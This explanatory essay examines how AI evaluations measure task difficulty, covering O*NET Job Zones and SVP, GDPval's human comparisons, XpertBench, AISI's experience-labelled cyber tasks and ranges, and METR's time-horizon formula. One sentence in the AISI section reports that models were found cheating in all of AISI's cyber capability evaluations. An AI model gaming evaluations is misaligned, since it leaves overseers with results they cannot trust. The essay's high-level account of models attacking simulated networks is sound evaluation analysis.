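_Procedures for O*NET Job Zone Assignment_ (Rivkin and Craven, 2021) describes how occupations are assigned to Job Zones. Two industrial psychologists separately read the occupation's description and tasks. Each picks a provisional zone based on the education that respondents say is necessary, so a bachelor's degree points to Zone 4 and anything beyond it to Zone 5. They then consider experience and training, which may lead them to raise the zone, especially for occupations that need little schooling. They compare the result with the occupation's previous zone, another government classification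 and the zones of related jobs. For example, physical therapists are in Zone 5, their assistants in Zone 3 and their aides in Zone 2, as expected on a career ladder. A senior analyst settles disagreements.

A Job Zone is therefore mainly a measure of education. Its link to time comes from an older scale, Specific Vocational Preparation (SVP), which O*NET OnLine's *Specific Vocational Preparation (SVP)* defines as the time a typical worker needs to learn the techniques, information and facility required for "average performance in a specific job-worker situation". The scale has nine levels:

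| SVP level | Preparation time |
|---|---|
| 1 | Short demonstration only |
| 2 | Longer than a short demonstration, up to 1 month |
| 3 | Over 1 month, up to 3 months |
| 4 | Over 3 months, up to 6 months |
| 5 | Over 6 months, up to 1 year |
| 6 | Over 1 year, up to 2 years |
| 7 | Over 2 years, up to 4 years |
| 8 | Over 4 years, up to 10 years |
| 9 | Over 10 years |

The bands get wider as the times get longer. Level 3 spans two months and level 8 spans six years, so an occupation that takes five years to learn has the same level as one that takes nine.

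When O*NET began, its developers matched more than 12,000 job titles from the old dictionary to 1,122 broader occupations, averaged their SVP levels and sorted the occupations into five zones. These ran from Zone 1, for little or no preparation, through "some", "medium" and "considerable" to Zone 5, for extensive preparation. In February 2026 O*NET merged the lowest two. Rivkin and Gregory (2025), in *O*NET Job Zones in Transition*, explain that automation and rising skill requirements had left few occupations in Zone 1. The current zones correspond to SVP as follows:

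| Job Zone | Preparation | SVP range | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Very little to some | Below 6.0 | Up to 1 year |
| 3 | Medium | 6.0 to below 7.0 | Over 1 year, up to 2 years |
| 4 | Considerable | 7.0 to below 8.0 | Over 2 years, up to 4 years |
| 5 | Extensive | 8.0 and above | Over 4 years |

The equivalent times are approximate. O*NET's *Job Zone Reference* lists electricians as an example of Zone 3, but they must first complete a three- or four-year apprenticeship or several years of vocational school. That is at least a year longer than the zone's SVP range allows. The mismatch is unsurprising because analysts now assign zones largely by education, while the SVP ranges come from ratings made for the old dictionary.

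An occupation's zone can also change when the work has not. In July 2026 the Department of Labor moved computer systems analysts from Zone 3 back to Zone 4, as the law firm Greenspoon Marder told its clients. This raised the job's preparation time on the SVP scale from at most two years to at least two years. Employers welcomed the change because it helps them argue in work visa applications that the position needs a bachelor's degree.

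### From an occupation to a single task

SVP describes the time needed to reach average performance in a whole occupation, whereas an experience label, such as the "ten years" that AISI attaches to its hardest cyber tasks, describes one task. An occupation's SVP level therefore can't simply be applied to its individual tasks, though the two measures are easy to confuse because both are in years.

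Physical therapists show why. They are in Zone 5, so their SVP is over four years. The table below lists five things a physical therapist might do in a week. The learning times are illustrative estimates for a beginner, because O*NET rates each task's importance, relevance and frequency but not how long it takes to learn.

| Task | Time to learn it to an average standard |
|---|---|
| Prepare a treatment room and help a patient onto the table | One or two days |
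| Measure how far a knee bends with a hinged ruler | A few days, plus practice |
| Teach standard exercises after a routine knee replacement | Several weeks |
| Plan rehabilitation for a stroke patient who also has heart disease | Years of study and supervised practice |
| Recognise that a patient's back pain may come from a tumour and needs a doctor | Years, with enough unusual cases to learn from |

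O*NET's career ladder supports the top rows of this table. Aides help to prepare rooms and move patients, and their occupation requires far less preparation than the therapist's. These tasks are no harder when a therapist does them. If an evaluator labelled all five tasks "over four years" because they belong to the therapist's occupation, an AI system could earn that label by writing out an exercise sheet.

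An occupation's level usually overstates the preparation that its routine tasks need, but it may understate what its hardest tasks need. Electricians are in Zone 3, yet one who traces an intermittent fault through a building that four previous owners have rewired may be using fifteen years of experience. Average performance in the occupation doesn't require that skill, because the average electrician can call someone who has it.

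An experience label counts years in the profession, whereas SVP includes apprenticeships and the vocational part of a college course. Someone can therefore meet a four-year SVP requirement on their first day of paid work. SVP also excludes the time a fully qualified worker needs to get used to a new job, which is when people acquire most of their context. For example, it does not count the month a therapist who changes hospitals may need to learn the records system and find out which surgeons are easy to reach by phone.

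### How OpenAI built GDPval from O*NET

The most prominent AI evaluation based on this system is GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025. OpenAI presents it as the next step after evaluations based on exam-style questions, software repairs and freelance programming jobs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations. Most published results use a "gold" subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation.

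From each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, the team selected the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the highest total wages. GPT-4o classified every O*NET task in an occupation as digital or not, and the occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weighted total. A task's weight depends on the average of its O*NET ratings for frequency, importance and relevance, each divided by its maximum. For example, a task with a frequency of 5 out of 7, an importance of 4 out of 5 and a relevance of 90% would score (0.71 + 0.80 + 0.90) ÷ 3 = 0.80. An equally important task that only 30% of workers do, with the lowest frequency rating, would score 0.41. The second task would get about half the weight of the first, though it takes up far less than half as much time.

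Workers in the selected occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Patwardhan and colleagues say that budget constraints kept them from covering more occupations. The resulting sample covers well-paid or very common computer work, not work in general. Up to 40% of an included occupation can consist of non-digital tasks, which the evaluation leaves out.

The team recruited professionals with at least four years of experience in the occupation (14 on average) and a record of promotion, recognition and management. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and fewer than 10% of applicants contributed tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a spreadsheet, a legal memo or a slide deck, both based on work the professional has done. Other people then reviewed every task at least three times,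 and five times on average. Contributors estimated that the median task would take four hours, though a few would take weeks.

The 14 years refer to the experience of the people who wrote the tasks; GDPval doesn't label how much experience each task requires. Its occupations include counter and rental clerks, whom O*NET lists alongside dishwashers as examples of its lowest zone. A clerk may have 14 years of experience, but most of the work can be learned in months. Even in law or engineering, senior people spend much of the day on work that a second-year colleague could do. A headline such as "AI matches professionals with 14 years' experience" is therefore accurate about the professionals but easy to misread as a claim about the difficulty of the work. Years of experience are also only weakly linked to performance.

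### What a win or a tie means

Graders from the same occupation see the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them by the human professional. They rank the deliverables, taking over an hour per comparison. In the original study, each model attempted every gold task three times and three people graded each attempt, so a model's score is based on nearly 2,000 comparisons. However, the human baseline for each task is one deliverable by one person.

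A win means a grader preferred the model's work to that person's, and a tie means the grader thought they were equally good. Neither shows that the work was correct or fit to use, since a model can win with poor work if the person's is slightly worse. A model that wins or ties 50% of comparisons is also somewhat below parity, which is 50% plus half the share of ties. If two equally skilled professionals competed and tied in 10% of comparisons, each would win 45% and so win or tie 55%.

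GDPval's graders often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a model win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a human win as 0, and calculated the agreement between two graders as one minus the difference between their scores. Agreement averaged 71%, compared with the 50% expected if both graders picked winners at random. If every comparison has a right answer and each grader independently finds it with the same probability, 71% agreement means that each grader is right about 82% of the time. A model whose work was better on every task would then win only about 82% of its comparisons. The maximum win rate is probably higher than that, because graders agree more when the gap in quality is large, but grader error still makes high GDPval scores harder to tell apart than they look.

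The comparisons were not perfectly blind either. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Graders could often have guessed which document was written by AI, and their opinion of AI writing might have biased their judgment.

In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 came top, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues originally described this as just over half of tasks, then corrected it to "just under half" in a later version. Claude did best on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions. GPT-5's win rate was 39.0%, compared with 12.5% for the older GPT-4o.

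Other professionals reviewed a sample of the comparisons GPT-5 had lost to human work. They rated about 29% of these losses as bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that would have been dangerous or seriously harmful in real use. In another 23%, they thought the model's work was better after all. Most of the rest were usable but weaker than the human version. A 3% rate of catastrophic failure among losses may be tolerable for a stage plot, but not for a diagnosis.

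Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying the model first. The professional waits for the model, reviews its work, and does the whole task again if the work isn't good enough:

expected time = model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

Professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's work. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, which makes it 90 times as fast as a person if nobody checks the result. Its win rate was 39%, so a professional who reviews its work and redoes the task when the work isn't good enough would need an average of 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. With GPT-4o, the professional would have been slower than without AI. If a model had a win rate of 85% and nothing else changed, the speed-up would be about 2.3. The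 estimate ignores the damage from catastrophic errors that the reviewer misses. It also assumes that a professional who rejects the model's work can salvage nothing from it, which is too pessimistic.

### Results in 2026

Scores had risen quickly by the first half of 2026, when OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. Counting ties this way favors the models, but the first two are still far beyond parity with the professionals who wrote the tasks. The more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, slightly less than the standard version, which suggests that differences of two or three points at this level mean little.

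Published results then began to omit the comparison with people. OpenAI released its next model in July, and the results table in *GPT-5.6* (2026) had no wins-or-ties figure. The table instead reported GDPval-AA v2, a version run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in which AI models do the judging. Its scores are Elo ratings, a system from chess that uses the gap between two ratings to predict the result of a match. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

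Systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* reports that this version set the work of human professionals at roughly 1,000 points. GPT-5.5 scored 1,494, which implies an expected score of about 94% against the professionals, with ties counting as half. This is well above the 84.9% that OpenAI had reported for the same model, even though OpenAI's figure counts ties in full. The set-ups differed, so the model may have done better work in GDPval-AA v2. AI judges may also rate AI work higher than human professionals do. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their automated grader, built on GPT-5, agreed less with people when it judged capable OpenAI models.

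The current version, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, has no human reference point. It fixes the scale by giving one AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 1,600 points. In late 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856, all within one another's margins of error. Claude Opus 5.5's 266-point lead over the DeepSeek model means it would be expected to win a little over four times in five, but the scores don't show how either model would do against an accountant. The original paper noted that stronger models could replace the human baseline as AI improved. Using a model as the baseline keeps the ranking informative, but a place near the top is no longer evidence of expert-level work in the sense that the 2025 results were.

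### What fully specified tasks leave out

GDPval gives the model everything it needs in one message, and the model responds once. Professional graders rated 89% of the gold tasks as well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work. But in many jobs, writing those instructions is the difficult part. For example, a client says that sales are down, and the consultant has to work out that an analysis of returned goods would be useful and that a warehouse manager has the data.

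To test how much context matters, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, removing hints about where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. The test covered only one model, from 2025, and an early version of the tasks, so newer models may do much better. It also didn't compare GPT-5 with people given the same shortened requests. A professional from another company would probably do worse with them too, and only a colleague who already knew the context could fill in the gaps from memory.

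GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software, personal data or communication with other people. This leaves out most of the judgements that cognitive task analysis tries to uncover, because professionals can't put knowledge they can't state into a request. GDPval's coverage of the remaining work depends on how finely one divides that work. The 220 items in the gold subset cover 26 of the 41 broad "work activities" that O*NET lists for these occupations (63%), but only 208 of their 1,470 specific tasks (14%).

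Newer evaluations include some of the missing context. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes AA-Briefcase, in which an agent works on tasks from simulated multi-week projects and must find what it needs among thousands of files, including chat logs and emails. APEX-Agents spreads professional work across several applications. The agent in AA-Briefcase still can't ask anyone questions, though asking is often the quickest way for a person to find out what a client wants.

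### XpertBench and a different way to recruit

*Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, presents 1,346 tasks from finance, law, education, healthcare, engineering, computer science and the humanities. Contributors needed at least three years of practical experience, compared with four for GDPval. They also had to pass an exam in their field and complete a trial task that a senior specialist reviewed. About 61% came from leading Chinese universities, and the group held 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences.

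The lower experience requirement doesn't make these people weaker experts. An exam and a reviewed piece of work are direct evidence of ability, while requiring four years of experience instead of three barely helps to identify experts. GDPval's selection gives more weight to career history, and a record of promotion may reflect skill with people that no exam would detect. Both teams asked for several kinds of evidence, as Hoffman recommends.

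GDPval's contributors aimed to write tasks that represented their occupation, while XpertBench instructed its contributors to write tasks that the best models would probably fail. XpertBench then kept the tasks that were hard for AI but still typical of the profession. A low score on such a set partly reflects this selection.

XpertBench scores a model's work against a list of checkpoints rather than against a person's work. Most tasks have 15 to 40 checkpoints, which experts refine from an AI-written draft and weight from 1 to 10. An AI judge, guided by an example that human experts have marked, decides whether the answer meets each one. The score is the weight of the checkpoints met divided by the total weight. This shows what an answer lacks, but it can understate serious errors. Suppose a model's legal opinion relies on a repealed law, which could lose the client the case. If the opinion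 fails only one checkpoint, with a weight of 10 out of a total of 120, it still scores 92%.

On a subset of 245 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest with 66.2%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 64.8%. GPT-5.4's scores ranged from 84.7% in finance to 42.8% in engineering and applied sciences. Liu and colleagues conclude that there is a significant "expert-gap" between AI and professionals, but their results table lists 14 models and no people, so readers can't tell whether the gap exists or how wide it is. Professionals might meet 95% of the weighted checkpoints, or only 60% if they leave things out because they are busy.

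GPT-5.4's 64.8% on XpertBench also can't be compared with the 83.0% that OpenAI reported for it on GDPval to judge which benchmark is harder, because the first is a share of checkpoints and the second is a share of contests with a human opponent. A human baseline for XpertBench would be fairly easy to produce, because each contributor already supplied a reference answer. Scoring those answers would overstate the contributors' performance, since the checkpoints were partly derived from the answers, but a second professional could attempt a sample of the tasks and the same judge could mark the results.

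## Labelling tasks by the years of experience they need

The best-known experience labels are the ones AISI gives its cyber tasks. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that in 2025 a model completed a task that typically requires over ten years of experience.

The labels apply to AISI's "narrow cyber suite". In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained computer system, and it succeeds if it retrieves a hidden string of text.

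### The four levels

In the report's glossary, AISI defines four "task difficulty levels". Each definition describes a person rather than a task.

| Level | Professional experience | Knowledge | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | None stated | School to university level, with some technical skill but little or no knowledge of cybersecurity | Data analysts, engineers |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | At least university-level knowledge of security | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals |
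| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years, or specialist expertise instead | Technical expertise in a specific area, for those who qualify as specialists | Ransomware developers, analysts who monitor networks for intrusions |
| Expert | At least 10 years | Deep knowledge of different areas of attack and defence | Veterans of the field |

The definitions combine years of work, breadth of knowledge and type of person, which can place the same person at different levels. A researcher who has spent fifteen years studying the security of one brand of phone has an expert's years of experience but a practitioner's breadth of knowledge. A nineteen-year-old who specialises in the same phones counts as a practitioner too, because the definition accepts specialist expertise in place of experience. So under AISI's definition, a practitioner-level task doesn't always require three years of experience.

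The criminal examples are more useful as a guide to threats than to difficulty. An official may want to know whether a model can now do work that used to require a ransomware developer. But a ransomware developer and an analyst who monitors a bank's network do different work, and each might fail at tasks the other finds easy.

AISI defines a task's level by the skill and experience a human would need to complete it. This makes sense for years of experience but less so for breadth of knowledge. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, AISI acknowledges that even expert-level tasks of this kind test specific skills in isolation. Such a task is unlikely to require deep knowledge of both attack and defence, so its label presumably reflects a narrower standard than the glossary's definition of an expert.

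### Inconsistent descriptions

The report's list of milestones puts apprentice-level tasks at less than one year of experience, while its glossary gives one to three years. The glossary is probably right, because AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, also gives one to three years. The milestone compares apprentice-level tasks in 2023 with expert-level tasks in 2025, so the lower figure makes two years of AI progress look larger. But the glossary has no category for someone six months into a first security job, who is no longer a non-expert but not yet an apprentice.

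*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's press release for the report, described the expert task as "requiring up to 10 years of experience". Taken literally, this is a much weaker claim than the report's, because "up to 10 years" also covers a task that anyone could learn in an afternoon. A reader who had only the press release and the four definitions might place the task at practitioner level, which ends at ten years.

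AISI itself sometimes drops the word "typically". In March 2026, its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* mentioned expert tasks "requiring 10 years’ worth of experience". Without "typically", the phrase sets a minimum requirement instead of describing what most people need.

### What AISI has published about the labels

AISI has published the definitions, success rates by level and the number of tasks at each level in a 70-task subset of the 96-task suite. The subset contains 18 tasks for technical non-experts, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. AISI has also released a version of the software framework it uses to create and run such tests. It keeps the details of high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse.

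In the report, AISI does not explain who assigns the labels, how many people judge each task, how often they agree, or whether anyone revises a label after seeing results. It also uses the same scale in two ways, basing the level of a narrow task on the skill and experience a person would need, but the level of a stage in a longer simulated attack on its complexity. The two may usually coincide, but a complex task can consist of many steps that a patient beginner could follow.

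Secrecy is a good reason to withhold the tasks, but the number of raters and their rate of agreement would not help an attacker. This information matters most at expert level, where there are so few tasks that one doubtful label can change the result. Suppose a model always solves six of the eight expert tasks and never solves the other two. It scores 75%, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points by the formula AISI uses. Relabelling one of the unsolved tasks as practitioner level would raise the model's expert score to 86%, while relabelling one of the solved tasks would lower it to 71%.

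### Results by level

In late 2023, models succeeded in under 9% of attempts at apprentice-level tasks. The success rate was just over 10% in early 2024 and about 50% for the best models in 2025. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025.

A year later, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and the model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks. Models had taken about two years to go from a success rate of under 9% to 50% on apprentice-level tasks.

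Part of the later rise may come from a higher limit on tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. AISI caps how many a model may use on each attempt. Mythos Preview could use up to 50 million on practitioner and expert tasks, twenty times the limit for the two lower levels. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that models solved about 8% of the narrow tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. A model may therefore need a higher limit to complete a task, even though the task's label stays the same.

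Less restricted models have followed a few months behind. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download and modify, performed about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. This matters if the labels are meant to show who could carry out an attack, because a developer can't withdraw a model or ban its users once people have downloaded it.

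### The same tasks in hours

AISI also gives each task in the suite a length, the measured or estimated time a cyber expert would need. The longest task takes 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Every task labelled as needing ten years of experience therefore takes an expert at most a day and a half of work.

A task can be quick to complete but require years of experience. A surgeon, for example, may need a decade to learn an operation that takes two hours. Measuring tasks by time and by experience therefore gives very different impressions of the same test results. By mid-2025, the best models had an even chance of completing cyber tasks that would take an expert a little over an hour. In the same year, a model completed its first task at the ten-year experience level. An official might see AI as a useful assistant or think it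 had caught up with the most senior people in the field, depending on which result they heard.

Length and experience can also rank tasks differently. A long task may consist of tedious searching that an apprentice could do, and a short one may depend on something only a few specialists would recognise. AISI reports success by experience level and by task length separately, so readers can't tell how closely the two rankings agree.

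The results for Mythos Preview leave this open. In April it succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, but in May AISI reported that it completed all six tasks estimated to take eight hours or more on every attempt, with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time under the same limit, and the sixth when AISI removed the limit. The May results for Mythos Preview came from a newer version of the model, which may explain the whole difference. Alternatively, some of the expert-level tasks it failed in April may have been fairly short, in which case the labels reflect a kind of difficulty that the time estimates don't.

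AISI regards human baselines for completion time as "a more objective measure of task difficulty than alternative metrics". An experience label is one such alternative. But most of AISI's times are also estimates, and it has only a few human baselines for the six longest tasks, so the advantage of using times is smaller than it sounds.

### Longer simulated attacks

To test whether models can combine skills, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through in many steps. The Last Ones, the first range that a model completed, represents a small company's network. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

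Long sequences are hard even for a model that is good at each step. If each of 32 steps had an independent 95% chance of success and the model couldn't retry, it would finish 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish 72% of the time. Real agents can retry and recover from mistakes, so these figures are too pessimistic, but they help explain why Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert tasks and completed the 32-step range in only 3 of 10 attempts. On average, it completed 22 of the steps.

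| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| July | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
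| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |

The July result comes from a test that AISI ran jointly with its American counterpart, described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST notes that The Last Ones has no active defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms and deliberately includes a route through the network. The model also starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain.

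AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) answers some of these objections. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its builders did not plant a way in. The two models found their own routes, though they ran without the safeguards that apply in public use. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours and that the speed of progress surprised AISI. Solving Zero Energy is much better evidence of an experienced attacker's ability than success on any narrow task, however that task is labelled.

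### From a ten-year task to a ten-year veteran

AISI does not claim that models have the abilities of ten-year veterans, and it warns that results in controlled tests may not carry over to the real world. But its headline invites readers to reason as follows:

1. The task typically requires ten years of experience.
2. The model completed the task.
3. Therefore, the model has the capability of someone with ten years of experience.

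Even among people, completing a task that "typically" requires ten years of experience doesn't show that someone has that much, because the word allows for exceptions. Suppose a country has 1,000 security professionals, 200 of them with at least ten years of experience. If 60% of these veterans and 10% of the others can complete a task, then 120 veterans and 80 less experienced people can do it. Veterans make up most of the people who can do the task, so the label is fair, but the other 40% have less than ten years of experience.

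The label can also understate an achievement. If only 20% of the 200 veterans and 1% of the 800 others can complete a task, veterans make up 40 of the 48 people who can, or 83%. That justifies the ten-year label even more strongly, but a model that completes the task has done something most people with ten years of experience can't. "Typically requires ten years" fits both tasks, so readers can't tell from the label alone whether a model has fallen short of an average veteran, matched one or beaten most of them.

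The argument also generalises from a single task to everything a veteran can do. This is often reasonable for people, because someone who can solve a very hard security problem has usually spent years on related ones and learned a great deal along the way. A model acquires its skills differently, so one success is weaker evidence of its other abilities. The narrow suite also covers only part of the job. AISI's definition of an expert includes deep knowledge of defence, but the tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses, not protecting a hospital's network while its staff use it.

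A model that succeeds at attacking one difficult network may still fail at another. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the best result on The Last Ones but failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Some human attackers would surely also succeed on the easier network and fail on the harder one, so a claim about "a skilled attacker" depends heavily on the network under attack. The success of the two newer models supports a broader claim about them, though still one about attack rather than the whole profession.

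The premise that the task requires ten years of experience is a judgement. The model's success doesn't confirm it, because the model could have succeeded just as well if the task required less. Research on expertise gives some reason to doubt the premise. The ten-year figure comes from studies of top chess players and musicians, and Dieste and colleagues found that years in industry had no detectable effect on how well programmers did short, self-contained exercises. AISI's narrow tasks are also self-contained, though many are longer and require more specialised knowledge. Some people with four years of experience could plausibly do as well on them as people with twelve.

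Saying that a model completed a task also doesn't establish how reliably it can do so. In 2025 it was news when any model completed an expert-level task. An occasional success may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but on a well-defended network the first failure might alert the defenders. A company that hires a veteran to protect its systems expects them to be right nearly every time.

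Experts may not be very reliable on these tasks either. AISI's results by level don't include human success rates, so 73% could be better or worse than the average expert would do. A recorded success also doesn't always show the intended skill. In July 2026, AISI announced that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Given these doubts, a success on an expert-level task shows only that the model did something that someone at AISI thought few people could do without about ten years of experience. That was still worth telling a government in 2025, because models had rarely completed even apprentice-level tasks two years earlier.

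### The case for experience labels

The labels are easy to understand. A minister who hears that a model can do "tasks that usually take an experienced professional" learns roughly how serious the matter is, but would learn almost nothing from a score of 73% on level-four security tasks. The examples of criminals also help, because security officials already think about which groups could carry out which attacks.

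These labels are also cheap. To time ten professionals on a 12-hour task, an evaluator has to pay for up to 120 hours of work, and people with the right skills are in demand elsewhere. A specialist who knows the task could probably label it in minutes. If evaluators had to wait for human results on every task, they would test models on fewer tasks or publish later, when the results might be out of date because models improve so quickly. In April AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and by May a newer version had done so in 6 of 10.

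Models made progress on apprentice-level tasks before they completed any expert-level ones, which is some evidence that the levels rank tasks by difficulty on average, at least for AI. The results don't show how many years of experience each level requires. They would have looked the same if the top level needed five years of experience, or if it needed unusual talent and hardly any experience.

AISI could therefore defend the ranking without having to defend the figure of ten years. The simplest improvement would be to report the label as a judgement, alongside the success rate: "On tasks that our specialists think usually need ten years of experience, the model succeeded in 73% of attempts." This is longer than the headline version, but a journalist could still use it.

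### How to test the labels

AISI could start by asking several specialists to label the same tasks separately, without seeing any AI results. If they often disagreed about whether a task belonged at practitioner or expert level, the distinction between three and ten years of experience would mean little. AISI could also ask them to label some tasks again a few months later, to check whether they gave the same labels.

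Specialists can agree on a label and still be wrong about how hard a task is to learn, so evaluators should test the labels by giving the tasks to people with different amounts of experience. If the expert label is right, people with more than ten years of experience should succeed clearly more often than people with three to ten. Evaluators should also record how many similar problems each person has solved, since Quinones and colleagues found that such counts predict performance better than years do.

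The test would need more people than most evaluations recruit. Suppose 60% of veterans and 30% of practitioners can complete a task. An evaluator would need about 40 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. For a 12-hour task, that could take 960 hours of professional time. Shorter expert tasks would cost much less to test. The evaluator could also recruit fewer people if each person attempted several tasks.

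Some of the data may already exist. If AISI knows how long each of the experts it timed had worked in security, and who completed which tasks, it could publish a first check of its labels with little extra work. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a similar 2026 study by Lyptus Research, which also recruited ten security experts. Ten people are too few to settle whether a task needs ten years of experience, but their results could expose a badly wrong label. If three people with two years of experience completed an expert-level task within an hour, AISI would have good reason to move the task to a lower level.

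If a larger test finds that practitioners do as well as veterans on the expert tasks, the tasks could still be useful for tracking AI progress. But AISI would need to stop describing them in years of experience and find out what the people who solve them have in common.

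## Measuring a task's difficulty by how long professionals take

METR rates the difficulty of a task by timing people who do it, instead of asking how many years of experience it needs. Two evaluators who disagree about what counts as "expert level" can still agree that someone took 40 minutes. Timing also puts a three-second decision and a week-long project on the same scale. But evaluators still have to decide whose time to use, what to do when people fail, and what time to record for a task so long that nobody attempts it.

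### Timing the baseliners

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method with a suite of 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a set of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Another seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine learning research. METR wrote the other 66, which are single steps of a programmer's work that take at most 30 seconds, so that it could also measure old and weak models.

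| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite parts of a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times as fast on a graphics chip |

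METR hired software engineers, machine learning specialists and security professionals as baseliners for the longer tasks. They averaged about five years of relevant experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other baseliners. METR's own staff did the shortest tasks, in a web application that could time them to a fraction of a second.

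Kwa and colleagues expect that someone with a few years of experience could do most of the HCAST tasks. A 20-hour task may therefore involve a lot of work without requiring many years of experience.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times, so if they finish in one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because completion times differ by multiples, so one slow person can dominate an ordinary average, and because it better predicted the success of AI models. METR (2026) estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

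An AI agent then attempts each task about eight times. Some tasks give a continuous score, such as how fast a program runs, which METR converts to a pass or fail using a threshold set at human performance. METR groups similar tasks into families and gives each task less weight the larger its family is. In a family of 16 similar puzzles, each puzzle counts a quarter as much as a standalone task, so the whole family counts as much as four standalone tasks.

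### The formula

METR turns these results into a time horizon by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. The fitting procedure chooses h and β so that the predictions match the model's record as closely as possible. The horizon is h, because a task of that length makes the bracket zero, and the predicted chance of success is then σ(0), or one half. The value of β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

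Suppose a model has a horizon of 120 minutes and a β of 1, with natural logarithms. For a task that takes people 30 minutes, log 120 − log 30 is log 4, or about 1.39, and the predicted success rate is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/4), or 80%. For a task that takes 480 minutes, the difference is about −1.39 and the predicted success rate is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. When β is 1, the formula simplifies to h ÷ (h + t), so the model should succeed on about 92% of attempts at ten-minute tasks and 67% at hour-long ones.

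If β were 2, the horizon would still be 120 minutes, but the model would be more reliable on short tasks and less reliable on long ones, with a predicted success rate of 94% on the 30-minute task and 6% on the 480-minute task. METR therefore also reports an 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or 30 minutes in the first example. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so a β of 1 is fairly realistic.

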